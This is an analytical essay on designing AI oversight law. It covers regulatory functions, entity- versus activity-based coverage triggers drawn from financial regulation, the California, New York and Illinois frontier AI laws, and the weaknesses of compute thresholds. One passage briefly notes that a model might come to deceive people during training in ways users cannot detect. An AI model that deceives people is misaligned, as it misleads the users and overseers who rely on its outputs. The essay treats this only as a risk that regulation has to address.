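| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide what is safe enough | Standards | Not a separate area | Expectation setting and harmonisation |
| Look for dangers in advance | Part of each developer's framework | Systemic risk assessment | Understanding opportunities and risks |
| Check systems and claims | Assurance | Evaluation and verification | Evaluation and monitoring |
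| Pass on news of harm | A duty that supports assurance | Serious incident reporting | A registry, under informing officials and the public |
| Follow the automation of AI research | Transparency | Not a separate area | Absent |
| Forbid or stop dangerous conduct | Emergency authority | Prohibitions, with monitoring | Absent, since the list covers non-binding measures |
| Track computing power | A threshold for coverage | A threshold in some definitions | A mechanism, under evaluation and monitoring |
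| Make someone pay for harm | Left to existing state law | Not a separate area | Absent |

Drafters can also use Schwab and colleagues' distinction between provisions that create a body and provisions that require a body to do something. "A Coordination Centre is established" creates an organisation but gives it no oversight task, whereas an instruction to keep a register of AI risks across the economy does. Of the 136 provisions they found on evaluation and verification, 23 set up institutes, test environments or programmes without requiring anyone to evaluate anything. A government could cite all 23 as progress, but anyone checking them against a list of functions would find the work of evaluation still unassigned.

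All three lists include checking, but none includes compensation as a separate function, probably because the lists focus mostly on what regulators and international bodies do, and compensation is largely the work of courts. ARI's plan nevertheless relies on compensation, since a developer that passed every inspection would gain no immunity from lawsuits. A list that omits the work of courts is therefore incomplete.

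### A core of four functions and two additions

Verification, incident reporting, liability and compute accounting make a reasonable core because they cover what is needed both before and after a harm. Before anything goes wrong, somebody has to track computing power to learn who is developing powerful AI, and verify what developers claim about it. Afterwards, incidents have to be reported to someone who can act, and those liable have to compensate the people harmed.

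The case is stronger for some functions than for others. Verification is the safest choice because three quite different exercises all led to it. Incident reporting belongs on the list because checks will sometimes fail, and it is the function governments most often neglect. Schwab and colleagues recorded 78 confirmed absences of reporting duties against 27 actual provisions. Liability is the only one of the four that deals directly with repair. Compute accounting is the most doubtful entry. It may be a function or only a tool for the others, depending on how much can be learned from computing power.

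There is a strong case for adding standard-setting to the list, because a verifier needs something to verify against. Schwab and colleagues found that most provisions calling for tests don't specify the threshold, the benchmark or what failure means. ARI separates two questions that an examiner might answer: whether a developer follows its own framework, and whether that framework meets the minimum federal standards. Without a standard, an examiner can answer only the first, and a company with a weak framework passes as long as it follows it.

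The case against including standard-setting is that nobody yet knows what many of the standards should contain, and a bad one could last for years. ARI proposes a fixed cycle of review in which the regulator can change technical requirements but may never lower the level of safety. This partly answers the objection, although regulators would have to measure safety well enough to know it had not fallen. Standard-setting passes all three tests, and a drafter should add it to the list.

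Emergency powers need rewording before they can go on the list, because an emergency order is a mechanism. The function is to stop a dangerous activity when ordinary procedures would be too slow. This function also passes the tests, since an agency or a court could perform it and the need for it does not depend on any particular kind of model. It is needed alongside evaluation because an evaluation body may have no power to act on what it finds. Eleven jurisdictions in the twenty-jurisdiction study have an evaluation body, but only the European Union has given its body that power.

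Such a power is open to abuse. ARI's version would allow named senior officials to halt a model's development, internal use or release, and to recall a model already deployed. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Leaving the function off the list would not stop governments from exercising this power. According to ARI, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. A written power with a time limit and court review looks safer than that practice.

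### Are the functions stable?

Merton and Bodie's premise that functions outlast institutions rests on about five thousand years of finance, but AI oversight has no comparable record. Schwab and colleagues trace general-purpose AI as a regulatory concept to the EU's 2024 Act and note that governments wrote much of their material between 2023 and 2026. That period is too short to show which functions will last.

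The premise also holds that functions vary less than institutions from country to country, and some evidence supports this. All of the twenty jurisdictions except South Africa have a provision in at least one of the four areas, and eleven have provisions in all four. Their legal arrangements differ much more. South Korea has one general statute and a decree under it, while the United Kingdom governs AI through sixteen instruments and has no general AI law. This is roughly what Merton and Bodie would predict.

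The agreement among the eleven jurisdictions is weaker support than it looks. The four areas were chosen in advance, partly from the EU Act, so the study could not have found that countries care mostly about something else. Governments also took ideas from the same few international texts, so their matching lists are not independent evidence. Coverage is also thin in places, as only five jurisdictions have more than one provision in every area.

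Most of these functions are older than AI, which is the best reply to concerns about the short record. Before AI, financial supervisors collected incident reports, certification bodies checked other people's claims, and courts awarded damages. This much longer history of overseeing risky activities makes it reasonable to expect that checking, reporting and compensation will still be needed in twenty years. It does not show that the list is complete. Tracking how far AI systems automate their own development, for example, has no obvious counterpart in banking supervision, and other new functions may appear. A drafter can rely on the entries while leaving room to add more.

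### Does form follow function without competition?

The other premise is harder to defend for AI oversight. Merton and Bodie rely on competition for profit to improve institutions, but a safety institute that does its job badly does not lose customers to a better one.

Governments seem instead to have chosen the form of AI oversight for convenience. They gave AI work to existing ministries and supervisors, which mostly kept their old powers and triggers for action. Schwab and colleagues warn that an AI failure may trigger no duty if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. Of the 31 bodies that governments created or proposed specifically for AI, four have enforcement powers, and one of these exists only in a Kenyan bill. Organisations may also copy one another for appearances. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa cite a long line of research in which organisations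 adopt procedures because they look legitimate, not because they work better.

Some of this apparent misfit may be deliberate. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit, and they might submit fewer if it could punish them. India's guidelines separate incident reporting from penalties to encourage people to report. Institutions can also have influence beyond their formal powers. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat ministry guidance as an order, even where no law backs it. Still, these cases don't explain why so many evaluators have nobody to pass a worrying result to.

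One of two good replies to the objection is that the premise was never a guarantee, even in finance. *Modern Financial Systems* reads Merton and Bodie as claiming that organisations tend towards an efficient structure without necessarily reaching it. This lowers the standard public bodies have to meet, but it does not supply the missing pressure.

The better reply is that lawmakers can create some of the pressure themselves. ARI's plan would end the whole regime after nine years unless Congress renewed it. It would stagger reviews of how well each function had worked, and the Government Accountability Office would review every function before the deadline. Government examiners would also keep doing a share of the inspections even if private firms took over much of the work, so that each could expose the other's mistakes. For public oversight, "form follows function" works better as an instruction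 to lawmakers than as a forecast. Lawmakers could use regular reviews of each function to decide which bodies to keep, but a renewal deadline is a crude substitute for competition because a deadlocked Congress could let even an effective regime lapse.

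## Deciding which firms and activities are covered

A list of functions does not by itself oblige anyone to do anything. Each function needs a duty-holder, and the trigger decides who that is. Drafters of AI rules have four kinds of trigger to choose from:

- An entity-based trigger depends on a feature of a firm, such as its revenue or its spending on research.
- A model-based trigger depends on a feature of a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.
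- A use-based trigger depends on what people do with a system. Texas legislators considered one in HB 1709, a 2025 bill on systems that affect access to jobs, loans or insurance.
- An activity-based trigger depends on one kind of conduct, whoever engages in it. A rule for everyone who sells access to a powerful model would be an example.

Activity-based triggers are the closest to functional regulation. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make the fullest argument for entity-based triggers. Ball also wrote *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

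### The argument for regulating firms

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws on the most advanced general-purpose AI apply to the large companies that develop it. They leave narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, to other rules. They would keep model-based and use-based rules, but in a smaller role.

One argument for covering firms rather than models is that firms change more slowly. In the United States, five to ten firms build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Legislators without technical training can keep track of these firms and roughly what they spend, but models are harder to track. Around the time of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by computing for longer before it responds, and a smaller version called o1-mini. The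 smaller model could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly used less computing power than the bill's threshold, so SB 1047 would not have covered it.

This is good evidence that models change quickly, but it does not show that firms are stable. Corporations have existed for centuries, but particular kinds, such as American savings and loan associations, come and go. A rule triggered by spending, whatever the kind of company, avoids most of this problem.

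Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many risks come from how a firm behaves. A developer might fail to stop a foreign government from stealing a secret algorithm, or might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Rules about models would not address either failure. Risks can also come from combining models. Suppose a firm has a highly capable agent that knows nothing of unpublished research on biological threats, and a much weaker model that knows about this research. The two may be unsafe together even if each is fairly safe alone, and someone who examined them one at a time could miss this.

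For these reasons they think AI development resembles banking more than drug manufacture. American law regulates drugs product by product. This works because drug development is slow, and once a pill has left the factory, the manufacturer rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A widely used AI system is more like the bank product, because people keep finding new ways to attack it and the developer has to keep watching.

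Their remaining premise is that nobody can foresee the uses of a general-purpose system. Some of the most worrying risks, such as a model that deceives people, may also develop during training, and users can do little to detect them. Use-based rules can also burden many people. HB 1709 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system with a material effect on hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, which they say the bill would have exempted, but a larger employer would have had the same problem. The problem comes partly from the bill's broad definition of a decision. A narrower definition would have spared the employer, but it would not have dealt with deception that begins in training.

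Another practical advantage of regulating firms is that lawmakers do not have to define a "new model". Developers constantly adjust and combine existing models, so if each new model triggered a disclosure, someone would have to decide how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they find in any of their systems. Between reports, developers would disclose any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a serious risk, whatever they called it.

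### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Their sample trigger covers any person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Covered research means work to develop or train advanced models on large and varied datasets, with the stated or foreseeable aim of handling a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person. Lawmakers could change the amount, count only spending on computing, or combine the spending test with one based on the models themselves.

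The definition mentions training, datasets and neural networks "or comparable machine learning architectures", so a different way of building AI could make it outdated. Someone also has to decide which salaries and computers count as research. But companies already classify their research spending for tax purposes, and classifying it would probably be easier for their accountants than counting FLOP would be for their engineers.

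A company might try to avoid coverage by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before. Company law sometimes lets a court disregard the legal separation between a subsidiary and its owner, and banking regulators treat firms under common control as one. An attempt would also be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

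Ball and Ramakrishnan find under-coverage a harder problem. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, many people outside the covered firms could misuse them. They argue that regulating the leading firms would still be necessary, because new dangers will often appear there first, but they accept that it might not be enough. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone else. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They favor investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack instead.

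### What constrains a firm and what constrains an activity

Financial regulators have argued over the same choice for years, partly because the terms are loosely defined. In *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, three economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation that serves central banks, classify rules by what they constrain (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022). In their scheme, an activity-based rule constrains one activity taken alone, while an entity-based rule constrains a combination of activities inside one firm.

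A cap on mortgages at, say, 80% of a house's value is activity-based, because a lender can apply it without looking at the rest of its business. It remains activity-based even if the law imposes it only on banks, although other lenders could then make larger loans. A bank's minimum capital requirement is entity-based, because it depends on the riskiness of all the bank's lending.

The classification separates whom a rule covers from what it requires them to do, two questions that AI proposals often conflate. A law could use a firm's spending as its trigger and then regulate a single activity, such as releasing a model. It could also use a model's training compute as its trigger and then regulate the firm's hiring, security and internal controls. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour basing both the trigger and the requirements on the firm, though they call the second combination a sensible intermediate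 step.

According to Borio and colleagues, activity-based rules work better when the problem stems from disruption of the activity itself and regulators can constrain that activity without considering what else the firm does. Entity-based rules work better when the danger is that a firm combining several activities will fail. Banks are the standard example because the risk comes from funding long-term loans with deposits that customers can withdraw at once, and neither the loans nor the deposits would create it alone. The two kinds of rule can also reinforce each other, as mortgage caps and capital requirements do.

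The label "activity-based" can be misleading. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, described its approach to investment funds this way. But Borio and colleagues point out that important rules for funds, such as those on liquidity and borrowing, apply to a fund's whole balance sheet and are therefore entity-based.

They also reject a common argument for functional regulation, that it always puts competitors on equal terms. If a rule's purpose is to protect the whole financial system, it should be stricter for a payment provider that handles half the market than for one that handles a hundredth, because the larger one's failure would do more damage. The same reasoning would justify stricter duties for a company that serves a model to a hundred million people than for one with ten customers, so functional regulation of AI should not mean identical duties for everyone.

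In finance, the closest parallel to a large AI developer is a technology company that offers financial services. Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans and colleagues (2022) note in *Big tech regulation* that many of these groups already follow activity-based rules through licensed subsidiaries. But the greatest risks come from combining financial and other businesses, which share data and computer systems. A regulator could either separate the financial business from the rest or impose requirements on the whole group. Many AI developers are also part of larger groups, so a drafter who chooses an entity-based rule still has to specify which entity it covers.

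### AIG, Lehman Brothers and four designations

Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz (2019) argue in *Regulating Entities and Activities* that activity-based rules fail when used alone, drawing on the 2008 crisis. The insurer AIG nearly collapsed because its derivatives and securities-lending businesses interacted badly. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, borrowed short-term in several ways and put the money into mortgage securities that it could not sell quickly. A regulator looking at only one of these activities might have seen little danger.

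Regulators would also have to identify the dangerous activities in advance, and firms can switch to new ones faster than anyone can write rules. Kress and colleagues think it is easier to identify the dangerous firms. They would still keep activity-based rules, which work better when many firms make the same investment and all sell at once. Another weakness of entity-based rules is that customers can get the same product from a firm the rules do not cover, as Merton and Bodie's eleven ways to hold a position in the S&P 500 show. This is compatible with Kress and colleagues' argument, which concerns risks that build up inside a firm rather than business that moves between firms.

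The United States tried regulating both firms and activities. In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up of the leading financial regulators. The council could designate a nonbank firm as a threat to financial stability, which put the firm under Federal Reserve supervision. It could also recommend rules for risky activities, but other agencies could ignore the recommendations.

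The council designated AIG, Prudential and GE Capital in 2013 and MetLife in 2014. By the end of 2018 none of the four designations remained:

- The council released GE Capital in 2016, by a unanimous vote, after the company had shrunk by more than half and simplified its business.
- It released AIG in 2017 by six votes to three.
- MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal court overturned its designation. The court held that the council should have considered how likely MetLife was to get into distress and estimated the losses that would follow. The council dropped its appeal in January 2018.
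- It released Prudential in late 2018.

GE Capital's case suggests that designation can work, because the company reduced its risks to escape it. The other three show how easily an entity-based rule can lapse when regulators have to choose each firm by name. Kress and colleagues object that regulators cannot estimate the probabilities the MetLife ruling required, because there have been too few comparable crises. An AI agency that had to prove the likelihood of a catastrophe before covering a developer would find this even harder, because it would have no past catastrophes to count. A numerical trigger written into a statute avoids this problem, because the agency does not have to prove how likely an individual firm is to cause a catastrophe.

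In 2019 the Financial Stability Oversight Council decided to try activity-based measures first and to consider individual firms only in rare cases. In 2023 it dropped that order of priority. Its *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) proposes to restore that order and require a cost-benefit test for each designation. These reversals had more to do with who controlled the council than with changes in finance. They resemble repeal more than a rule going out of date, and better wording would not have prevented them.

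### Fixing the duty by function and finding the duty-holder by size

The two approaches are easier to reconcile than the debate suggests, because whom a rule covers can be separated from what it requires. A rule can define the duty by function and use the entity as a replaceable way of finding someone to perform it. None of the works above states the reconciliation in this form.

In the earlier example, the duty is to find out whether a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons. Today a drafter might give this duty to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, because they build the most capable models. If cheaper methods later let smaller companies build equally capable ones, lawmakers could lower the figure or replace it with another test without changing the duty.

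California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), already does something like this. It requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and states the purpose of each one. For example, "large frontier developer" should be defined "so that it applies to well-resourced frontier developers". The department must also consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

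The reconciliation fails in at least three situations. In one, the risk arises from the firm as a whole. A duty to examine how a company's models, staff and security practices interact makes sense only for an organisation that controls all of them, so no one else could take it over. AIG was such a case, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of the two models has the same structure.

Specifying a duty by function also fails when nobody can perform it. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot switch off their copies. A drafter can still describe the function of stopping a dangerous system, but no firm can perform it for every copy, whatever trigger the drafter chooses.

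The third failure is political. If the method for identifying duty-holders is easy to replace, officials could easily use that flexibility to leave no firm covered. After the council released Prudential, the Federal Reserve still had the legal power to supervise designated firms, but there were none left. A drafter can reduce this danger by keeping the trigger in the statute and letting the agency extend but not narrow it. Some firms will then stay covered after the reason for covering them has gone.

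### The state laws and five cases

California, New York and Illinois now use nearly the same triggers. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun to train one. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. Counting their revenue prevents the simplest kind of evasion, which is to develop the model in a subsidiary with little revenue.

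All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents, publish basic facts about each model they release, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and report on risks from internal use.

New York adopted the same definitions by amending its RAISE Act. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the original act as applying to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment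 replaced the compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so several companies that shared a training run might count as one developer. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners, and renew it whenever a frontier model changes owners. This is useful because a company that buys a finished model has not trained it, so on a literal reading it may not be a frontier developer.

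Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports the same two thresholds for Illinois, where the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful today. Limiting the full duties to a few companies will therefore depend increasingly on the revenue test.

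The table below applies these triggers, and some alternatives, to five hypothetical businesses. The last two triggers are invented for comparison. The start-up has no revenue and spends $2 billion a year on AI research. The fine-tuner spends $80 million further training an open-weight model. The host runs an open-weight model on its own computers and sells access. The agent user is an ordinary business that runs thousands of AI agents. The large developer is an established company with billions in revenue. None of the first four is affiliated with a large developer.

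| Trigger | Start-up | Fine-tuner | Host | Agent user | Large developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over $1 billion a year on AI research (Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Over 10^26 FLOP in training (state laws, basic duties) | Yes, once a large enough run begins | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| The same, with over $500 million in revenue (state laws, full duties) | No | Unclear, and only with the revenue | No | No | Yes |
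| Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing (New York's original test) | Yes, after one such run | No | No | No | Yes |
| Affecting access to jobs, loans and similar (HB 1709) | Depends on use | Depends on use | Depends on use | Depends on use | Depends on use |
| Selling access to a powerful model | Once it sells access | If it sells access | Yes | No | Yes |
| Running many agents that act without approval | If it does so | If it does so | No | Yes | If it does so |

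Nearly every trigger covers large developers, so we learn little about which trigger is best by applying them to today's leading companies, and more by applying them to smaller and newer businesses.

Under the state laws, the start-up could train one of the most powerful models in the world without having to write a safety framework. If it never released the model, it would not have to publish anything about it, though it would still have to report serious incidents. New York's original test would have covered the start-up, but the amendment excluded it. A company with $2 billion to spend is surely "well-resourced", so the revenue test misses a company that California's statement of purpose includes. Spending is a better measure of what a developer can build than revenue, which measures what it has sold. A drafter could cover both companies with high spending and companies with high revenue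 by making either measure sufficient.

The fine-tuner is a harder case because, for the same budget, whether the law applies could depend on the price of computing. If computing costs $2 per chip-hour and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $80 million buys 40 million chip-hours and about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. At $1 per chip-hour, it buys about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above it.

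The state definitions complicate this further because they count the original training run as well as later changes. Suppose the open-weight model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the fine-tuner added 5.8 × 10^25. The total is nearly 1.5 × 10^26, which makes the result a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company did so alone. On this reading, the model is a frontier model with no frontier developer. A court might instead count the original run towards the fine-tuner's total, since the specification the fine-tuner has to meet includes that run. Lawmakers could settle this by defining the developer as whoever takes a model over the threshold.

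No trigger based on development covers the host or the agent user. A duty based on activity would cover hosts, which can do things the original developer cannot, such as cutting off a customer who seems to be planning an attack. However, if the trigger were selling access to a model known to be dangerous, companies would have a reason not to test their models, an objection Ball and Ramakrishnan raise against any trigger based on dangerous properties. A better trigger would be selling access to any model above some level of general capability, with a duty to check the model or rely on someone else's check.

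A business that uses AI agents is the weakest candidate for new duties aimed at catastrophic risk, because it neither built the model nor supplies it to others. A use-based rule would cover the business if its agents screened job applicants, but not if they negotiated with suppliers. A duty to be able to stop its own agents would be more useful, since the business is often the only party that knows what permissions they have. This duty would need a minimum scale to exempt a shop with two agents, and that threshold could quickly become outdated as agents get cheaper.

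### How far behind open-weight models are

How much these gaps matter depends largely on how soon open-weight models match the ones that large developers keep to themselves. In late 2026, the best open-weight models were months behind the best publicly available closed models.

Estimates of the gap between closed and open-weight models rest on tests, which are an imperfect guide to danger, and leave out models that the leading companies have not released. Still, a gap of months makes Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about under-coverage pressing. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability and open-weight models keep following at this distance, anyone with suitable computers could have the same ability a few months later. California's yearly review of its definitions would be too slow.

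Some open-weight models come from companies that an entity-based rule can reach. Meta, which released the weights of its Llama models, easily passes the revenue test, and SB 53 would apply to it in full if it trained a model with enough computing power. Developers abroad are harder to reach. Crowell & Moring reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, but a state attorney general may have little power to enforce them against a company with no American offices or assets.

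The short gap also strengthens the case for regulating the largest developers. They are likely to encounter new dangers first, and a duty to report them would give everyone else a few months' warning. Hosts could use that time to prepare restrictions, and hospitals and power companies could repair weaknesses in their systems. A drafter would require the developers that spend the most to look for dangers, and require anyone who sells access to a comparable model to act on the warnings. Neither requirement would cover a person who runs a downloaded copy at home, and stronger defences may be the only remedy for that part of the risk.

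## Measuring the computing power behind AI systems

Several of these triggers depend on counting computing work, and a count can be accurate yet omit what regulators need to know. Merton and Bodie described the same problem in bank accounting, which recorded value but not risk. Their example is a savings bank that earns fixed interest on mortgages and pays floating interest to depositors, so it suffers when rates rise. The bank can remove much of this risk by entering a swap in which it pays a fixed rate and receives a floating one. Its balance sheet doesn't change, however, because a new swap is usually worth zero and is therefore neither an asset nor a liability. The balance sheet also wouldn't show a swap in the other direction, which would increase the bank's exposure.

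Merton and Bodie doubted that most firms used such contracts to hide anything; the accounts just had no place to record them. They suggested that a standard system of risk accounting could start from the systems that firms dealing in complex securities had already built for their own use.

A training-compute figure has a similar gap because it measures only the FLOP used to train a model. If a developer lets the finished model work a hundred times longer on each question, the model may solve problems it couldn't solve before, but its training figure stays the same. The figure also stays the same when someone gives the model new tools or runs a million copies of it.

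Reading a large FLOP figure as a measure of danger would be a mistake, since a weather-forecasting model can use as much computing as a chatbot. Merton and Bodie complained of a similar error in finance, where people quoted the notional principal of swaps, the sum on which the parties calculate interest, as if it were the amount at risk.

### Estimating the computing work

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Two approximations cover most cases:

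Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as much computation per token because the computer also works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the estimate for those models includes only the parameters used.

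Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. If customers then use it heavily, it might process 10^15 tokens, equivalent to a trillion answers of a thousand tokens each. That would take 2 × 10^11 × 10^15, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 22 times as much as the training.

A rule that counts only training leaves out more than 95% of this computing. Including it in the total would still not measure danger, because a trillion answers about recipes would count as much as a trillion answers about viruses. A regulator can better judge what a model can do from the computing spent on a single hard task than from the total.

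### The lines in current rules

| Line | Source | Effect | How it can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines | Suggests that a model is general-purpose, if it can also generate language, or images or video from text | The Commission revises its guidelines |
| One third of the original model's training compute | The same guidelines | Suggests that a company modifying another's model has become its provider | The Commission revises its guidelines |
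| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Creates a presumption that the model poses systemic risk | The Commission adopts a delegated act |
| 10^26 FLOP | California, New York and Illinois laws | Makes the model a frontier model | The legislature amends the law |
| 10^26 FLOP | President Biden's 2023 executive order | Required reports to the federal government | The Commerce Secretary could set new criteria, until President Trump revoked the order |

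The lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is a rule of thumb for identifying general-purpose models, and comes from guidelines that the European Commission issued to explain the Act. A model that transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it passes this threshold, because it can do only one kind of task well.

The 10^25 threshold is also somewhat flexible. A developer whose model passes it can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but must prove it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that they will, which often means before training starts.

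The guidelines allow an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate in either direction. If the developer in the example reported 9 × 10^24, the actual figure could be from about 6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, so an honest estimate would not show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

No one has shown that models become dangerous at either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the 10^26 line in California's vetoed bill as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4. Proposals for international agreements vary even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, and the four that set figures would prohibit training above levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The range probably reflects differences in the drafters' caution more than any measurement of risk.

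The EU guidelines' one-third rule for modified models resolves a case that the American state laws leave unclear. In the earlier fine-tuning example, a company spent 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP modifying an open-weight model that had taken 9 × 10^25 to train. That is more than a third of the original compute (3 × 10^25), so the fine-tuner would normally become the provider of the new model under the guidelines. It would also have to assess systemic risks, because the original model's training compute was above 10^25. If the fine-tuner could neither learn nor estimate the original figure, the threshold would be a third of 10^25.

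The Commission chose a relative test because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. One weakness is that small changes can accumulate. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the training compute of the model they receive, the total grows to 2.2 times the original, but on a literal reading of the test, none of them becomes a provider.

### What is hard to count

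Ball and Ramakrishnan list several kinds of computing that a definition of training compute has to include or exclude. The Commission's guidelines settle some of these cases. Their general rule is to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some important exceptions.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the developer strengthens whatever led to good answers. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, about 99% of training compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers put the later stages, which include reinforcement learning, at 10% to 20% and expected the share to grow. If the 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the example covered only pretraining, the total would be exactly 10^25 with a 10% share for later stages and 1.1 × 10^25 with a 20% share.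 Including the later stages could therefore change whether the EU presumption applies. Under the guidelines, developers count the computing that updates the model but need not count the computing used to train separate reward models, which score its answers.

**Synthetic data.** Developers often train one model on text generated by another. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the guidelines count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. They do not count the compute used to train the model that generated the samples. Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, generates 5 trillion tokens, which a developer uses to train a model with 20 billion parameters. Generating the text takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP and training the small model takes 6 × 10^23. The total of 5.6 × 10^24 is below the EU threshold of 10^25,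 even though the small model was trained on the output of a model that used twenty times the threshold.

Training runs often crash, and the developer has to restart from a saved copy. Under the Commission's general rule, the lost work probably doesn't count, because it added nothing to the finished model. The guidelines also exclude exploratory research. Excluding this computing makes sense for estimating what a model can do, but not for estimating what a company could build next, because the company may soon use the same computers to train a much better model.

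**Learning after deployment.** If a model keeps adjusting its parameters while people use it, all its computation could count as training. The example model would then rise from just under the EU threshold to above the American one without anyone starting a new training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a definition this broad would make the threshold worse at separating more capable models from less capable ones. The EU position is unclear, because the guidelines tell developers to monitor the total throughout a model's life, while the Act's preamble refers to work done before deployment.

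A developer could use a model above the threshold to find a more efficient design, then train a new model with that design and far less computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the new model should be covered because of its origin, and how to treat the models it helps design in turn. The guidelines exclude computing that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans". If an AI system runs the experiments and learns the lessons itself, that exclusion may no longer apply, and much of a company's research computing might then count towards its next model.

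These questions have workable answers, but companies can exploit each one. A company near the threshold can stay below it by choosing data that takes less computing power, splitting work differently between stages or interpreting an exclusion in its favour. Toner and Fist, drawing on expert workshops held around 2023, compare this with an American rule that makes banks report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to break large transactions into smaller ones. States can also answer the questions differently, so two laws with the same threshold may cover different models.

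### Capable models below the line

OpenAI's o1-mini is the best-known case of a capable model that was probably below the threshold. OpenAI did not publish its training compute, so this is an inference from the model's size. The small o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months of o1's release. Coding skill is more relevant to danger than mathematical skill because it helps with cyberattacks.

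More recent estimates suggest this was not an isolated case. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model when it came out in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, yet it seems to have used only about three times as much training compute. If the estimate is right, GPT-5 was above the EU line but was not a frontier model under the American state definitions. OpenAI could still be covered because of a larger model, but duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover GPT-5. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its open-weight model DeepSeek-V3, a third of the EU line.

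*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that all existing threshold regimes ignore inference, the computing a model uses when it runs. It suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. These figures are illustrative, and the trade-off between training and inference surely differs from task to task. The paper also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to stay below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an already trained model.

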